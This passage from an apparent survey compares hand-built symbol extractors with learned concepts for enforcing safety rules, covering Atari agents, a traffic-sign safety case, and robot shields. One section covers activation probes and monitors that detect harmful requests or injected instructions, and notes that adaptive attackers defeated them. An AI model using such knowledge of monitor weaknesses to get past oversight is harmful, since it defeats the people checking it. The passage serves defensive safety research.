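A camera doesn't provide a list of objects, so the researchers also simulated an imperfect detector that missed 5% of objects and gave slightly wrong positions. Agents with neural policies still learned to play about as well in every game except Kangaroo. However, a safety rule may fail the first time the detector misses an object, even though an agent can still score well after many such misses.

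Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, trained an extractor that learns to reconstruct each frame from separate objects and uses their movement to locate them. A program then groups the objects by appearance. The extractor trains without labels, and only a small labeled set is needed to name the groups.

Detection was best in Boxing and slightly worse in Pong, where the extractor often missed the ball. It was worst in Skiing, where the extractor correctly detected only about four of every five objects and classified many trees as the player. The researchers did not train an agent for Skiing, because its reward comes so late that even ordinary deep agents struggle with it.

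For the other two games, they compared supplied and learned objects, using both a neural policy and readable rules derived from it. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing. For each game, the table shows results for the network design that worked best with learned objects and readable rules.

| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy, supplied objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Neural policy, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
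| Readable rules, supplied objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Readable rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Deep agent that sees the screen | 16.4 | 90.3 |

Using learned objects instead of hand-built extraction reduced performance slightly in Pong but greatly in Boxing, although detection was better in Boxing. One possible reason is that the detection score counts an object as found if its estimated centre is close enough to the true one, so it ignores small position errors that may matter in Boxing. Engineers should therefore test an extractor at the precision their rule needs. Each result comes from a single training run, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

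The rules were also less readable than the name suggests. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there were many rules with long conditions and that several could recommend different actions at once.

### Learning what "left of" means

Even with perfect object positions, someone has to define the relations between objects. In Kangaroo, "left of a ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. In Skiing, the player has to judge "left of a flag" before reaching the flag.

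*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written definitions of such relations with learned ones, using supplied objects for both. In its method, a language model first writes a general definition as code. A small network then learns its own definition, and is trained both to stay close to the language model's version and to raise the game score.

In simplified games without enemies, the learned definitions did almost as well as the hand-written ones. The best learned version scored 3,625 in Kangaroo and 981 in Seaquest, compared with 3,683 and 983 for the hand-written definitions. The language model's definitions scored only 910 and 559 when the agent used them unchanged.

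Results on the full games were mixed. In Kangaroo, the agent with learned definitions had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times with hand-written definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with hand-written definitions had the highest score but never rescued all the divers, while an agent with learned definitions did so about once per game.

Some learned definitions were also wrong. In a few cases, "left of ladder" was true for a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because reaching it earned a large reward. This is a serious problem for a safety rule. If training for speed could change what counts as "too close to a pedestrian", a car might learn to drive closer to people before the rule applies. Engineers should keep the definition of such a variable fixed, or train it only on labels.

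None of these experiments enforces a safety rule. A brief search found no paper that enforces the same safety rule over both hand-built symbols and learned concepts, although one may exist.

### When the game changes

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on modified Atari games. Most changes made the games easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the modified version stops all the cars. People's scores rose in 13 of 15 modified games, but every type of agent did worse overall.

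SCoBots lost the least, about 20%. Colour changes had little effect on agents that play from objects, but most changes to how the games work caused large losses. The resistance to colour changes may not carry over to camera input, because a program that reads positions from the game's memory doesn't need to recognise anything on the screen.

### A traffic-sign network in a safety argument

*Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) examines what a concept bottleneck model adds to a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its example is a car that returns control to the driver when it detects a roadwork sign, so the dangerous error is missing the sign.

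They trained a model with 43 concepts for colours, shapes, numbers and symbols, and gave its label predictor only hard values. They compared it with an ordinary network of the same type as the concept predictor, training each 50 times.

| Average on German traffic signs | Concept bottleneck model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% |
| Share of each sign type recognised | 95.72% | 98.63% |

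The loss of 1.7 points means that the bottleneck model made nearly three times as many errors. Its recognition rate for roadwork signs was also about 2 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute part of the loss to their use of hard concepts, which they chose in order to prevent leakage.

They then checked how the concepts affected the output on 12,630 test images. The model got every concept right in 12,288 of them and named the right sign in all of those. In the other 342, it got at least one concept wrong. It named the wrong sign in 285 of these and the right sign in 57. For example, it recognised the sign for the end of an 80 km/h limit although it had also detected a red border that wasn't there.

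Costa de Araujo and colleagues warn that many such cases would make the model's explanations less trustworthy. Here the label predictor may tolerate a few wrong concepts, because it receives only the hard concept values.

The concepts gave the safety case more detailed evidence. With an ordinary network, the researchers could set two requirements for the roadwork sign: how many of these signs the network must find, and how often it must be right when it reports one. The concepts let them add four more, for detecting the white background, the red border, the triangular shape and the roadwork symbol. They could also rank failures by the number of wrong concepts, and check at run time whether the concepts were plausible, for example whether each sign had exactly one shape and one main colour.

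These checks would have caught one of the failures that Heidemann and colleagues describe, in which the model detected no shape or colour for a priority-road sign. But they would have missed the most important failure, in which the best bottleneck model did not detect the symbol on a roadwork sign and classified it as Yield. Heidemann and colleagues had changed their concepts to prevent that confusion. The model also classified a warning about ice as "keep right", and the checks would have missed this too, because the seven wrong concepts were consistent with each other.

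The researchers doubt that the method will transfer easily to pedestrians.

### Reading a language model from inside or outside

For language models, the closest comparison is between a probe on the model's activations and a separate call to a language model that reads the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested both on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

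But the probes were more fragile. Existing designs trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and a new design only partly solved the wider problem of inputs unlike the training data. The best results came from using the probe's score when it was very high or very low and sending the remaining requests to a language model. With 8% of requests sent on, this made fewer errors than either method alone, though the measurements were imprecise. None of the methods did much to stop attackers who adapted to them.

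A probe could have another advantage if the original activations contain information that nobody can recover from the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the model's original activations, and others read activations that the same model produced for an altered copy of the conversation, such as a paraphrase or reformatted version.

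The monitors with the original activations did best in every test, but their AUC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the strongest alternative. This suggests that engineers can often move the extractor out of the original run with little loss, although the original activations had a larger advantage when a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. All the monitors used the same model, so the study doesn't show how well a completely different model would do.

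Experiments with robots support using separate checks. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a shield that checks a robot's movements against the positions of obstacles. One robot policy trained for safety still broke a constraint in 52.6% of episodes. On two other policies, violations fell from 42.0% and 44.8% with an earlier shield to 17.2% and 26.1% with the new one. But even with the new shield, the robots completed their tasks without a violation in only about 14% of episodes.

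### Five differences

The table compares the two approaches on the points that matter most for a rule.

| | Separate extractor, symbols chosen by people | Concepts inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | None if a program can read the values, as in Delfosse and colleagues' games. Grandien and colleagues needed only a few to name objects, but scores fell. | Costa de Araujo and colleagues labeled each type of sign instead of each image. Rozenfeld and colleagues generated a few hundred texts per concept. |
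| Hazards a rule can express | Only those with a symbol. Delfosse and colleagues' object lists could not describe the maze in MsPacman. | Also hazards without a template, such as threats in GAVEL. But Cheng and colleagues could not recover traffic in adjacent lanes. |
| Measuring errors | Engineers compare readings with known states, as Scarbro and colleagues did for conformal shielding. | Engineers compare concepts with labels. Costa de Araujo and colleagues found errors in 342 of 12,630 images. |
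| Distribution shift | SCoBots lost about 20% in Blüml and colleagues' modified games, with objects read from memory. | Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. |
| Constraining the model's reasoning | A shield such as the one in *CarryOn* constrains only actions. Removing a symbol works if the policy sees nothing else, as in Pong. | A bottleneck allows it. Costa de Araujo and colleagues' model always named the right sign when every concept was right. A probe only reads the model. |

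### Systems that combine the two

Many systems combine learned and hand-built parts. The hand-built extractors in Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning and conformal shielding each contain a trained detector. SCoBots are concept bottleneck models, but people chose their symbols and a separate program supplied the objects.

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes the opposite combination, in which people chose the symbols and probes read their values from the robot model's 33 hidden layers. The symbols describe the robot's surroundings and actions, such as whether it has grasped a particular bowl. A rule can use these symbols like any others, but the probes depend on the model they read, as Cheng and colleagues' characterisers do.

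*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) uses object detection without creating any symbols. It blacks out every part of the screen that isn't an object and gives the remaining pixels to an ordinary network. This reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut in Pong, but it produces no variables that a rule could refer to.

The more useful distinctions are therefore who chose the symbols and whether the extractor is separate from the model. Unlike a separate extractor, a probe needs retesting every time engineers retrain the model, because retraining can change the activations the probe reads.
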